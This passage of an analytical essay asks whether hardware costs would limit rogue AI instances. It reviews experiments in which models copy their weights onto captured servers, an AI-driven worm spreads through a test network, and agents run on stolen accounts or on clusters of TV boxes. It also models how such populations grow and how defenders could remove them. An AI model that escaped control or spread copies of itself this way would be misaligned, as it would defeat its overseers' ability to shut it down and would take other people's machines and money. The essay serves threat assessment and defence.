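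The most suitable graphics cards belong mainly to people who play PC games. Well over 100 million people use Steam, the largest shop for PC games, every month. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of them have a card with at least 24 GB of memory, there are between about 100,000 and somewhat over a million such cards. These fractions are guesses, and the total leaves out Macs with large memories, since Apple doesn't publish how many it sells. The true number is probably between 100,000 and a few million. By comparison, the GB200 and GB300 racks that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 contain about 3.5 million chips.

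The stock of machines is therefore large enough for the "thousands" of copies that Jeffrey Ladish warned about. A few thousand copies would need only a few percent of the machines in even the lowest estimate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that the largest consumer machines had 10 to 20 GB of memory for AI models in 2020 and now have 128 to 512 GB.

But their owners are already using those machines, so an instance that pays for its own hardware has to rent one or buy a new one. Few individuals rent out their hardware, and the marketplaces listed only a handful of GB10s in November. Buying avoids a landlord, but the instance would need a person to take delivery of the hardware, install it, and keep it powered and online. It would also compete with gamers and companies for new cards while memory is short. Scarcity is thus a weaker obstacle for consumer machines than for datacenter servers,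 and it limits how fast instances could multiply more than their eventual number.

### Short answers and long tasks

Epoch AI's 2025 study used benchmarks that consist mostly of single questions. A rogue instance has to find work, carry it out over many steps and recover from mistakes, which a model that is good at answering questions may not be able to do.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues put about a million single questions from real chats and reasoning tests to more than 20 small models. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one model succeeded. In ordinary chat, success meant that another model judged the answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. The 71.3% figure is more realistic for a rogue instance, which wouldn't know in advance which model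 would answer correctly.

Some of the models also ran as agents. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant with tools, Qwen3-30B solved 8.6% on the server and 6.4% on the M4 Max, where it ran in a more compressed form. The same model answered 76.9% of the questions on the MMLU-Pro exam correctly, so judging it by that score would badly overestimate what it could do alone.

Small size was probably not the main reason, since Qwen3-235B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, solved only 5.5% of the GAIA tasks. Both models date from 2025, and perhaps neither had enough training for this kind of work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues regard the agent tests as a sanity check because the tests covered only 245 tasks in total.

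The models of 2026 are much better agents than earlier ones. Artificial Analysis found that much of small open models' progress had been on multi-step work, and that they were weak on facts. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on its Agentic Index, against 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 36%, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort. So by April 2026, a model that matched GPT-5 on a mixture of tests also kept up with it on longer tasks. aibestat's *Qwen3.6 — 27B* reports a further jump within one release, from 41.6 to 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

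Much smaller models still perform poorly. Gemma 4 12B takes up about 6.7 GB and fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but Towards AI's *TAI #208* reports that it solved 18.2% of Terminal-Bench Hard, half the share solved by the 31-billion-parameter version. Towards AI would use it for inspecting documents and transcribing, a much narrower range of work than an instance would have to do to support itself.

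The newest model of this size is Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that it has 26.4 billion parameters, takes about 20 GB of memory and scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. It uses 3.4 billion parameters per token and passes each token through its middle layers three times, so it can reason more while writing less, which suits a slow computer. In the company's tests, a version without these loops needed 140% more computing power to do as well. Artificial Analysis found Inkling 2 Mini six times cheaper per task than a Qwen model. Thinking Machines also ran 20 characters in a simulated town at once on one MacBook, so even a laptop can support several simple agents.

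Inkling 2 Mini's score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis index isn't comparable with the 42 that Qwen3.5 27B scored in April, because Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index around harder tests, several of which require long work in a terminal or codebase. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in April, but the same model scored 29 on the later version. In that later comparison, published by NeuronFeed, a larger Inkling model with 975 billion parameters scored 41. The 12-point difference suggests that large models keep a clear advantage when the tests get harder.

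Programmers who use small models report similar results. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks. He called it very capable but used it for "small mundane tasks" and "nothing really impressive". *Local Models Within Reach*, by the security researcher msuiche, says that a 26-billion-parameter model now handles the reasoning and tool use that he struggled to get reliably from a 7-billion-parameter model the previous summer. Both men check what the model does, which nobody would do for a rogue instance.

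For work that people pay for, the evidence favours larger models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) reports that hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work. It argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. K3 needs more than 1.4 TB of memory, far more than any machine in the table has. A small model that matches the frontier of early 2025 is therefore only as capable as models that earned little.

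The same is true of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Two months later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index would have earned an average of only about $16 per attempt. If a small model of 2026 did equally well and attempted one project a day on an RTX 5090, it would earn about four times the daily cost of the card and its electricity, so hardware costs would not stop it. But clients would reject 39 of every 40 projects, and in December 2026 they can use Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeds on 41%.

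## Computing power that is taken and not bought

Premise 3, that a rogue instance must pay for its machine, is false in some cases. Criminals have long run software on other people's computers, and in 2026 they were also running AI models on other people's accounts. Somebody still bears the cost, though, and so has a reason to stop the instance.

| Where the model runs | Who bears the cost | What limits the number of copies | Who can switch them off |
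|---|---|---|---|
| On machines belonging to others | The machines' owners | The supply of poorly guarded machines with enough memory | Each owner, but only on their own machines |
| On a company's hosted model, through someone else's account | The account holder, or the provider where access is free | Spending caps, quotas and the number of accounts | The account holder and the provider |
| In the developer's own datacenter | The developer | The accelerators that the developer fails to monitor | The developer |

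An instance running without permission in its developer's datacenter would use accelerators the developer had already paid for, but the developer could shut down every copy there once it noticed them.

### Copying a model onto someone else's machine

In Palisade Research's May 2026 trials, Air and colleagues told each model which of their deliberately vulnerable servers to take over. They made sure that the server had no defences and enough GPU memory for the weights. The open-weight models had to install copies of themselves. Claude and GPT models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because their own weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI.

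| Model doing the work | Where it ran | Model it installed | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 (80 GB) | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 (80 GB) | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s (160 GB in total) | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's servers | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) |

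These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals counted as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in only 7%.

Qwen3.6-27B had the best record of copying itself and needed only one chip. It did better than an older model with more than four times as many parameters, and at 4 bits it would fit on a gaming card, although Air and colleagues did not test it on one. Claude Opus 4.6 left copies of Qwen running, not copies of itself, in 81% of runs, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. Anthropic could have stopped Claude at any time, but it would have had no control over the Qwen copies. A strong model that cannot copy its own weights can therefore still start a population of weaker ones.

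Many runs failed after the model had gained control of suitable hardware. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the server in 28 runs and copied its weights there in 27 of them, but only 16 of the copies answered a question. Setting up the software to run the model was harder than copying the weights.

In most runs, the attacking model and its target were in separate compartments on the same GPU server, so the weights were copied only a short distance. Air and colleagues also ran a test on four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB accelerator. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from the first machine to the second, and each copy then made the next one. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total.

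Palisade rented all four machines from commercial providers, so the experiment shows what a model can do once it can reach a suitable machine, but not how often it would find one. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable enough to break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test that step.

### Machines without GPUs that borrow a model

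A population of rogue instances does not need a GPU in every machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines, that uses an AI model to decide what to do. The researchers released it into an isolated mock company network of 33 virtual machines, only five of which were meant to have GPUs. A copy of the worm on any of the other 28 sent its prompts to a machine that held the model, then acted on the replies.

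The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, quantised to fit on a single 80 GB GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself onto an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It was slower than ordinary worms. Guan and colleagues report that it needed about five days to reach half the network, because each new machine took hundreds of calls to the model. They describe the attacker's cost per extra machine as zero. That is true of money, but infecting each machine used GPU time that the worm could have spent infecting another.

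The evidence that the worm could run on captured hardware is weaker than the headline result. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 trials at once, so the worm's model ran on a shared pool of laboratory GPUs in every trial. When the worm took over one of the five GPU machines, it started more copies of itself there but did not install the model. The team tested that step separately by giving the worm administrator access to machines with real GPUs. It got both the model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When the copy could rely on a model elsewhere, the rate was 94%. In Palisade's comparable trials, Qwen3.6-27B went from full control to a working copy 57% of the time. Both experiments suggest that installing a model on a captured GPU machine works more often than not, but neither shows a population running entirely on machines it had captured.

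The shared pool had 30 GPUs for 15 trials, or two per trial, and those two served about 20 copies of the worm, which gives an idea of how many GPUs such a population needs. At the typical November rent of $33 a day for a similar card, two GPUs would cost about $460 for the week, or $23 for each machine that the worm reached. Stealing the computing power would therefore save little money. For an instance that runs a small model, the main advantage of stealing is that the instance doesn't have to find a seller willing to deal with it, although some sellers ask no questions.

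Sharing also creates a weak point. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies would carry on and could retake machines that the owner had cleaned. But the survivors need access to at least one GPU machine. If the mock company had cleaned its five GPU machines and the worm had no working GPU machine elsewhere, the copies on the other 28 machines would have had no model to use. A defender who finds the few machines that run the model can disable the rest, unless small devices can run a model together, as discussed in "Television boxes and other small devices".

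The mock network was also easy to spread through because every machine had at least one weakness, all of them could reach one another, and none ran active defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can hide. It adds that patching, isolating machines, dividing networks and revoking passwords would still stop the worm from spreading.

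### Hosted models on someone else's account

Thieves can use a strong model without capturing any hardware by using a company's account with an AI provider, which leaves the company with the bill. This practice is known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have faced hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges and that underground markets have formed around stolen access. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that Google's security firm Mandiant has seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves.

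The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial of real businesses each used $133 of inference a day. At that rate, $100,000 of stolen inference a day would keep about 750 agents running on leading models, and they would not need to rent accelerators or find customers. An agent could also buy stolen access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim bore almost $1 million in costs. The service's price comes to about $2 a day, less than half the $4.18 that an instance needs to run a small model on its own $4,000 computer.

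Thieves avoid the bill by using someone else's account, but the bill also alerts the account holder to the theft. In one case the thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and several victims had never used the provider's AI services before their bills arrived. Sugue lists spending caps and a quota for each model among the recommended defences, and a cap of $1,000 a day would limit the thieves to seven or eight agents like those in the trial. A large company might overlook one extra agent for months, but it would be unlikely to overlook 750. A large population would therefore need many accounts with a few agents on each, and each holder could close their account.

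*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 public software projects that let other programs run inference through the free versions of AI products. About 93% of the projects were created in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could check, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved. Providers pay for this inference and limit the total amount by keeping each free allowance small.

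Other owners run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet. An outsider can then use the model without copying any weights, but is limited to the model the owner chose. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study based on a decoy server of this kind, explains that the owner may receive a large bill if the server passes requests on to a hosted model, and that the owner's own work slows down or stops if the model runs on the server itself.

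### Agents that copy their instructions but not their weights

Some agents could multiply while the model's weights stay in a datacenter. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, consists of the program, a model that it usually calls over the internet, and a few text files with the agent's instructions and memories. Only the text files distinguish one agent from another, and they take up around 50 kilobytes, about a millionth of the size of Qwen3.6-27B's weights. An agent that spreads by copying these files to a new server and starting the program there is called a personality self-replicator.

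Premise 1 does not apply to the copies, because a server that only stores text and sends requests can be very small, and some companies offer such servers for free. The agent also benefits whenever the provider releases a better model, so unlike an escaped copy with fixed weights, it need not fall behind newer models over time.

Copies that run through a model provider depend on companies that can cut them off. The provider can block their accounts, the hosting company can close their servers, and a card issuer can stop their payments. If the provider learns to recognise the agents' requests, it can stop thousands of copies in one day, which no owner of a captured machine could do.

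But an agent of this kind can change providers, because its instructions work with any sufficiently capable model. It could also switch to an open-weight model on a captured or rented machine. No single company could then cut it off, and it would become a rogue instance in the strict sense. Its work would probably get worse, since the small models that fit on one GPU are less capable than hosted ones. Cutting off personality self-replicators thus pushes them back towards the hardware that the objection is about.

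Some agents may keep running only because nobody checks that they have stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population" and keep consuming resources. Outsiders could trace their actions to the organisation, which could presumably stop them by closing its accounts, if it knew which ones they were using. The paper predicts that no single party could enforce a shutdown if such a population also found its own computing power.

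### The case that GPU machines are too few and too closely watched

Someone who accepts all this can give up premise 3 and still expect few rogue instances. Only a small fraction of servers have suitable GPUs. Their owners watch them and have a financial reason to keep them in use, since an H100 that would rent for $66 a day earns its owner nothing while a stranger's model occupies it.

Running a model on a hijacked chip is also hard to hide, because the model occupies memory for as long as it runs. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B leaves only about 24 GB free on an 80 GB chip, so many of the owner's jobs would fail to start. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites programs that mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines as a precedent for rogue agents, but those programs need much less memory and can more easily run alongside the owner's jobs.

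A rogue instance would also compete with criminals, who are evidently already searching for unguarded AI servers. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. As these decoys show, some servers that look unguarded are traps.

Even a small fraction of datacenter GPUs could be a large number of chips. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the company shipped 15 to 20 million datacenter GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. If owners neglected one in a thousand, that would be 15,000 to 20,000 chips. The fraction is a guess and could be much lower, since large companies that guard their equipment well own many of these chips. But at one copy per chip, a few thousand copies would need only a few neglected chips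 in every ten thousand. If each chip served ten, as in the Toronto trials, the same chips could support ten times as many copies.

Gaming PCs with large graphics cards add to the supply, and their owners employ no security staff. But people switch these machines off at night, and a player would soon notice if a model filled the card's memory and made a game run badly.

Owners also seem to watch their machines less closely than the machines' value would suggest, since companies typically took ten days to notice an intrusion. A large file transfer or heavy GPU use could reveal that a server has been captured, but Air and colleagues point out that both are routine at companies that work with AI.

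### What stays scarce when money does not

Crawley and Tanaka set out a simple condition for a population of agents that grows by taking over computing resources. Suppose that each agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability q, that each success adds κ (kappa) agents, and that a fraction μ (mu) of the existing agents is lost in the time an attempt takes. Then the population grows if

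κ × q > μ

and shrinks if κ × q is smaller than μ. Prices do not appear in the condition. Scarce hardware enters through q, because an attempt on a machine that cannot hold the model fails, and watchful owners enter through μ.

Palisade's figures give a rough example. If each success adds one copy, κ is 1. If owners find half of the captured machines within ten days, the population loses about 6.7% of its copies a day. If each copy makes one attempt a day and 33% of attempts succeed, the population would double about every two and a half days and pass a thousand copies in under four weeks. Instances that each earned $80 a day on a rented H100 would need about 13 months to reach a thousand.

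But that success rate comes from machines that all had suitable GPUs. If only one machine in ten did, q would fall to 3.3%, and at one attempt a day the population would die out. At that rate, it grows only if at least one in five of the machines it tries can hold the model. At one attempt an hour, one in 120 is enough. The outcome therefore depends on how long it takes to find suitable machines, which neither Palisade nor the Toronto team measured.

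Agents that work together could change this result. Crawley and Tanaka show that if a larger group is more likely to succeed in each attempt, there can be a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even though no single agent has become more capable. Removing copies early would then do more good than removing the same number later. Their model is deliberately simple, and they do not present it as a forecast.

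They also assume that κ is constant, meaning that computing power never runs short, and note that κ would otherwise have to vary with the population. Stolen hardware does run short, because each machine a copy occupies is one fewer for the others to find. If one in 50 of the machines within reach were suitable and each copy made one attempt an hour, growth would stop when copies occupied a little over half of the suitable machines, because new captures would then only replace the ones that owners reclaimed. If owners also secured each machine they reclaimed, the supply would keep shrinking, and the population would eventually die out unless other people put neglected machines online at least as fast.

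## Television boxes and other small devices

Even an instance that steals machines would find few with a suitable GPU. Television boxes, cameras and routers are far more common, and few people monitor them, but they have a few gigabytes of memory at most and usually no accelerator that could run a language model. If a capable model could run on such devices, premises 1 and 2 would both be false, because the machines it needed would be small, cheap and plentiful.

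On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who work on an Anthropic team that tests AI models for risky behaviour, published experiments on AI self-replication. According to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, they divide self-replication into four stages: a model finds other devices, gains control of one, gets a model running on it, and starts again from there. They tested parts of this process separately, with different models on different hardware.

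### One model on fifteen boxes

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them to run Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion parameters. Each box had 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per weight the model takes up about 13 GB, so no single box could hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through them in order. Each box stores a few of the layers, computes them and sends the result to the next box. Datacenter chips commonly split each layer and compute the parts at the same time, which is faster but requires several exchanges of data per layer. Each box needs only one exchange per token, so a slow network is enough. When the model has one job, only one of the 15 boxes is working at a time, so adding boxes adds memory but not speed.

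Because the boxes are so slow, they could be far apart without losing much more speed. If they were in 15 different homes and each handover took 50 milliseconds, the handovers would add 0.75 seconds per token and reduce the speed from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens per second.

Reliability is a bigger problem, because when any box drops out, the model stops until another box takes over its layers. If each box were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together 86% of the time. At 95% each, they would all be online together 46% of the time.

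Both problems grow with the size of the model. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up 377 GB at 4 bits. Running it would take 126 boxes with 3 GB to spare on each, and the handovers alone would take about six seconds per token. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. Such a model would need over 800 boxes and could write only about 2,000 tokens a day, even if the boxes did their arithmetic instantly. Splitting a model across small devices therefore helps an instance only if a fixed level of skill is enough and it doesn't have to keep up with the frontier.

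### What 33,700 tokens a day amount to

At 0.39 tokens per second, $825 worth of boxes generates about 33,700 tokens a day. The 50-step job described in "Falling token prices and rising hardware prices" involves 100,000 tokens of new text. If the agent wrote half of that and read the other half, the writing alone would take about a day and a half. A reasoning model can use 20,000 tokens on a single answer, which would take 14 hours. To generate a million tokens a day, as many as a heavy AI user at Meta consumes, an instance would need 30 such sets, or about 450 boxes.

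Smaller models run much faster. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The board cost less than a tank of petrol and kept controlling the lights in Saxton's house during the test. The model took up 768 MB and generated about 13 tokens per second.

*Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a machine that a hobbyist built for $1,042 around three used V100s, the old datacenter chip that Puri used to estimate criminals' computing needs. The machine ran Qwen 3.6 35B at about 100 tokens per second.

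| Hardware | Price | Model | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One single-board computer | less than a tank of petrol | Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1.1 million |
| 15 TV boxes | $825 | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 | 33,700 |
| Desktop with unified memory | $4,000 | dense 27-billion-parameter model | 18 (calculated limit) | 1.6 million |
| Three used V100s | $1,042 | Qwen 3.6 35B | about 100 | 8.6 million |

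The V100s cost about a quarter more than the boxes and are some 250 times as fast, though they use far more electricity. Even with 15 jobs in progress, so that no box stood idle, the boxes would generate at most about 500,000 tokens a day, a seventeenth of what the V100s can.

An instance that pays its own way would therefore have little reason to buy TV boxes. The $825 for the boxes comes to 56 cents a day over four years, and electricity adds 27 cents if each box draws 5 watts. Moonshot would charge 13 cents for the same 33,700 tokens from the much stronger Kimi K2.6. The boxes break even at only 83 cents a day, against $4.18 for the desktop computer, but an instance that can earn 83 cents a day from such slow work would probably do better on a faster machine. TV boxes weaken the hardware-cost objection mainly because somebody can steal a great many of them.

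The boxes could probably run faster. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture of experts that uses about 4 billion parameters per token, or 2 GB at 4 bits. Saxton's board writes 13 tokens per second with a 768 MB model, so it must read its memory at 10 GB per second or more. If the boxes have similar memory, reading the weights takes only about 0.2 of the 2.6 seconds they spend on each token. Arithmetic, the network and the software take up the rest of the time, and better software could reduce some of that.

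### Setting up a model on an unfamiliar device

An ordinary worm's author has to prepare for each kind of device in advance. Zhou and Freeman argue that a worm with an AI model could adapt to an unfamiliar device by itself. The model has to choose software that suits the chip, find compatible versions and fix errors specific to that machine. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. The 9 types ranged from a Jetson Nano (a small Nvidia board for robots and hobby projects) to a Mac and an RTX 4090.

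That test measured skill but not how long the work would take on a weak device. Zhou and Freeman therefore estimated the time from the speed of the real boxes and the amount of computing a setup requires. 爱范儿 reports their estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as roughly 28 to 51 hours per setup. At 4 bits per weight, that model takes up 4.5 GB, so it would need at least two of the boxes.

In another experiment, each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherited the previous one's code, software environment and short notes on what had worked and failed. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in the later ones. Letting a small model query a stronger one for help made little difference, because the small model often couldn't identify what to ask.

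If each attempt takes 28 to 51 hours, whether or not it succeeds, producing a working copy would take between a day and a half and five days. That fits the forecast by Zhou and Freeman that such a population would take days to double. The inherited notes are good evidence that a population could improve without retraining or better hardware. But the notes help most when the next device resembles the last, and in that case an ordinary program that repeated the recorded steps would do nearly as well as a model.

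Saxton's test of Gemma 3 1B shows how a model that fits on one small device can perform. He gave it three rules to follow and a list of three household devices it could control, then scored its answers to six prompts against eight checks written beforehand. The model passed six of the eight. It turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33, as he had hoped, but it also produced a command for a nonexistent garage light that was not on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version would probably have done better, but it needed 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB free.

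Saxton concludes that computing power is "no longer the hard part" and that the hard part is controlling what a model may do. His results support premise 1 more than this conclusion suggests, because the model he could run was unreliable and the one he wanted to run did not fit. A replicator that makes up devices would waste most of its attempts. However, he tested only one model on one board with six prompts, and a model from a newer generation than Gemma 3 might do better at the same size.

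### The emulated network and its critics

Zhou and Freeman tested the whole cycle on an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

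Two simplifications made the experiment much easier for the worm than a real outbreak would be. The devices required no login, so the worm did not have to break in, and Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were far too small to run it. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm, much as the owner of a few GPU machines could have disabled the Toronto worm.

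Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, thinks the experiments do not support the warning. He pointed out that Anthropic's testing software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that access to the machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its title suggests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more favourable and saw the work as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

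Kurtzer's point about open access matters more here than the one about explicit instructions, since a model that has to break in will fail more often. But criminals have shown that cheap devices are often badly protected, so giving the model open access removes a step that is easier on TV boxes than on a well-run server. The explicit instructions are relevant to whether a model would decide to spread by itself, but they have little bearing on hardware, because a person could give a model the same instructions and then leave it unsupervised.

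The most damaging objection is that no single system did everything. Zhou and Freeman concede this, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". One model ran on real boxes but did not spread, while a different model spread but did not run on the devices it captured. The researchers also did the work of splitting Gemma across the boxes. The eight-machine test did not require a model to do what a small replicator with 26 billion parameters would have to do, which is capture several boxes, link them into a working chain and repair the chain when a box dropped out.

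Their warning therefore depends on a forecast. GLM-5.2 is capable enough but too large to split across boxes, and the models that are small enough, with up to about 30 billion parameters, are not yet capable enough. Small models have gained about 13.7 points a year on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. Zhou and Freeman calculated that if this continued, a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and expect that small replicators might become possible soon afterwards.

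The forecast is for a general score across a collection of benchmarks, and a model that matches GLM-5.2 on that score may still be worse at tasks with many steps on unfamiliar hardware. Tuning to benchmarks would widen that gap, though small models' recent gains on multi-step work suggest it may be narrowing.

The most relevant release since October is probably Inkling 2 Mini, about as large as the Gemma model on the boxes. Its good coding score is relevant to setting up software but not to spreading through a network. It would also be awkward to split across boxes, because the boxes holding its looped middle layers would have to pass each token around three times.

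### A botnet of two million boxes

Criminals already hijack small devices in large numbers and control them as a single network, called a botnet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Earlier in 2026, a network linked to the Chinese state took over 1,500 routers and other devices. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, therefore calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

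If every 15 boxes ran one copy of a model, a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with two million boxes, would support about 133,000 copies, far more than the "thousands" in Ladish's warning. But the whole botnet would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Renting those at October's rate of $66 a day each would cost about $2,640 a day, or 2 cents a day per copy.

The number of copies is a poor measure of how much a population could do. Sceptics who expect few copies would be wrong about such a botnet, but right that its total computing power was small. A large population of slow copies could still do harm. Zhou and Freeman stress that it would be hard to remove because it would have no central point to shut off. Blocking accounts with an AI company would not stop it either, because each copy would hold its own weights. Many copies could also work on separate small jobs, such as sending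 fraudulent messages, though none could finish a long job quickly.

If nobody removed any copies, a population that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to 133,000 in about seven weeks. Zhou and Freeman compare defence to public health, which aims to bring the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infection causes, below one. The outbreak then dies out even if defenders never find every copy. Crawley and Tanaka express the same condition, a reproduction number below one, with κ, q and μ.

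Internet providers are well placed to help. Several gigabytes of weights passing between household devices would be unusual traffic, and a model split across homes would keep those devices exchanging data. Zhou and Freeman cite research in which providers moved infected customers to a restricted part of the network and told them to clean their devices. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone, compared with 74% when customers received no notice.

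If infections disappear at a steady rate, a loss of 92% in 14 days halves their number about every four days, and a loss of 74% halves it about every seven. If each AI copy fitted on one device, the population of copies would have to double faster than this to grow. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, which is close enough to both figures that the population could grow or shrink.

A copy spread over 15 boxes is more fragile. It would lose about 1.4 boxes a day without notices and about 2.5 with them, but at 28 to 51 hours per setup it would add less than one a day. Unless setups on familiar boxes became much quicker, the copy would fail before it could make another. These removal rates come from older infections and may not apply to AI worms. Some boxes evidently stay infected for a long time, since Kimwolf could hardly have reached two million boxes otherwise.

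Manufacturers can also reduce the number of easy targets by not shipping devices with default passwords, which Britain and some other countries have banned. The bans work against ordinary worms too, but they do little about boxes people already own, and off-brand sellers are the least likely to comply.

### Newer devices with small accelerators

TV boxes are slow partly because they do arithmetic slowly. If 40 H100s equal two million boxes, each box performs about 20 billion operations per second. A model with 9 billion parameters needs about 18 billion operations per token, so a box would take nearly a second to read or write each token. Reading a fresh prompt of 25,000 tokens, typical for a coding agent, would take more than six hours.

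An edge accelerator, a small chip for AI arithmetic inside a phone, camera or laptop, would remove most of that delay. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a board for robots and cameras that sold for $249 at the end of 2024, is rated at up to 67 trillion operations per second. At that speed it would read the same prompt in about seven seconds. It reads its 8 GB of memory at 102 GB per second, so a 9-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights could write at most about 22 tokens per second. One board could write more than 50 times as much in a day as the 15 boxes, although with a smaller model.

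The accelerator does not make a larger model fit, though, so memory limits how capable a model the device can run. Microsoft's 2024 standard for Windows PCs with AI hardware requires 16 GB of memory and an accelerator rated at 40 trillion operations per second. 16 GB is enough for Gemma 4 12B, which is still weak at difficult command-line tasks. The memory shortage gives manufacturers a reason not to add memory to cheap devices.

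Edge accelerators also create work for a replicating model. Many chip makers supply their own software for running models, and a model that can't get it working has to fall back on the device's ordinary processor. But the 9-billion-parameter model in the study's tests failed on only one of nine very different types of hardware, so this probably slows replication more than it prevents it.

The devices with good accelerators also tend to be harder to take over. Phones and laptops get security updates for years, and their owners notice when the battery drains or the fan runs. Off-brand TV boxes stay plugged in, and few people would notice one running hot. For now, a replicator on household devices would mostly have to choose between a modest number of capable devices whose owners pay attention and a huge number of weak ones. That would change if cheap TV boxes came with 16 GB of memory and an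 accelerator.

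## The objection in 2030

By 2030, a computer that one person can afford should run models as good as the best public models of December 2026, so the hardware-cost objection will probably be wrong about models at that level. It will probably still hold for the best models of 2030, which will very likely need a datacenter. These forecasts are shaky because most of the trends behind them are only two to six years old.

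### When a gaming card could run a model as good as the best of 2026

Premise 1 is that a capable model needs a large, fast machine. The consumer lag is how far models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models of any size. By adding this lag to December 2026, one can estimate when a model as skilled as the best of that month will fit on such a card. Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months in August 2025, and more recent scores on its Capabilities Index suggest the upper end of that range. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 145.0 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 twelve and a half months earlier.

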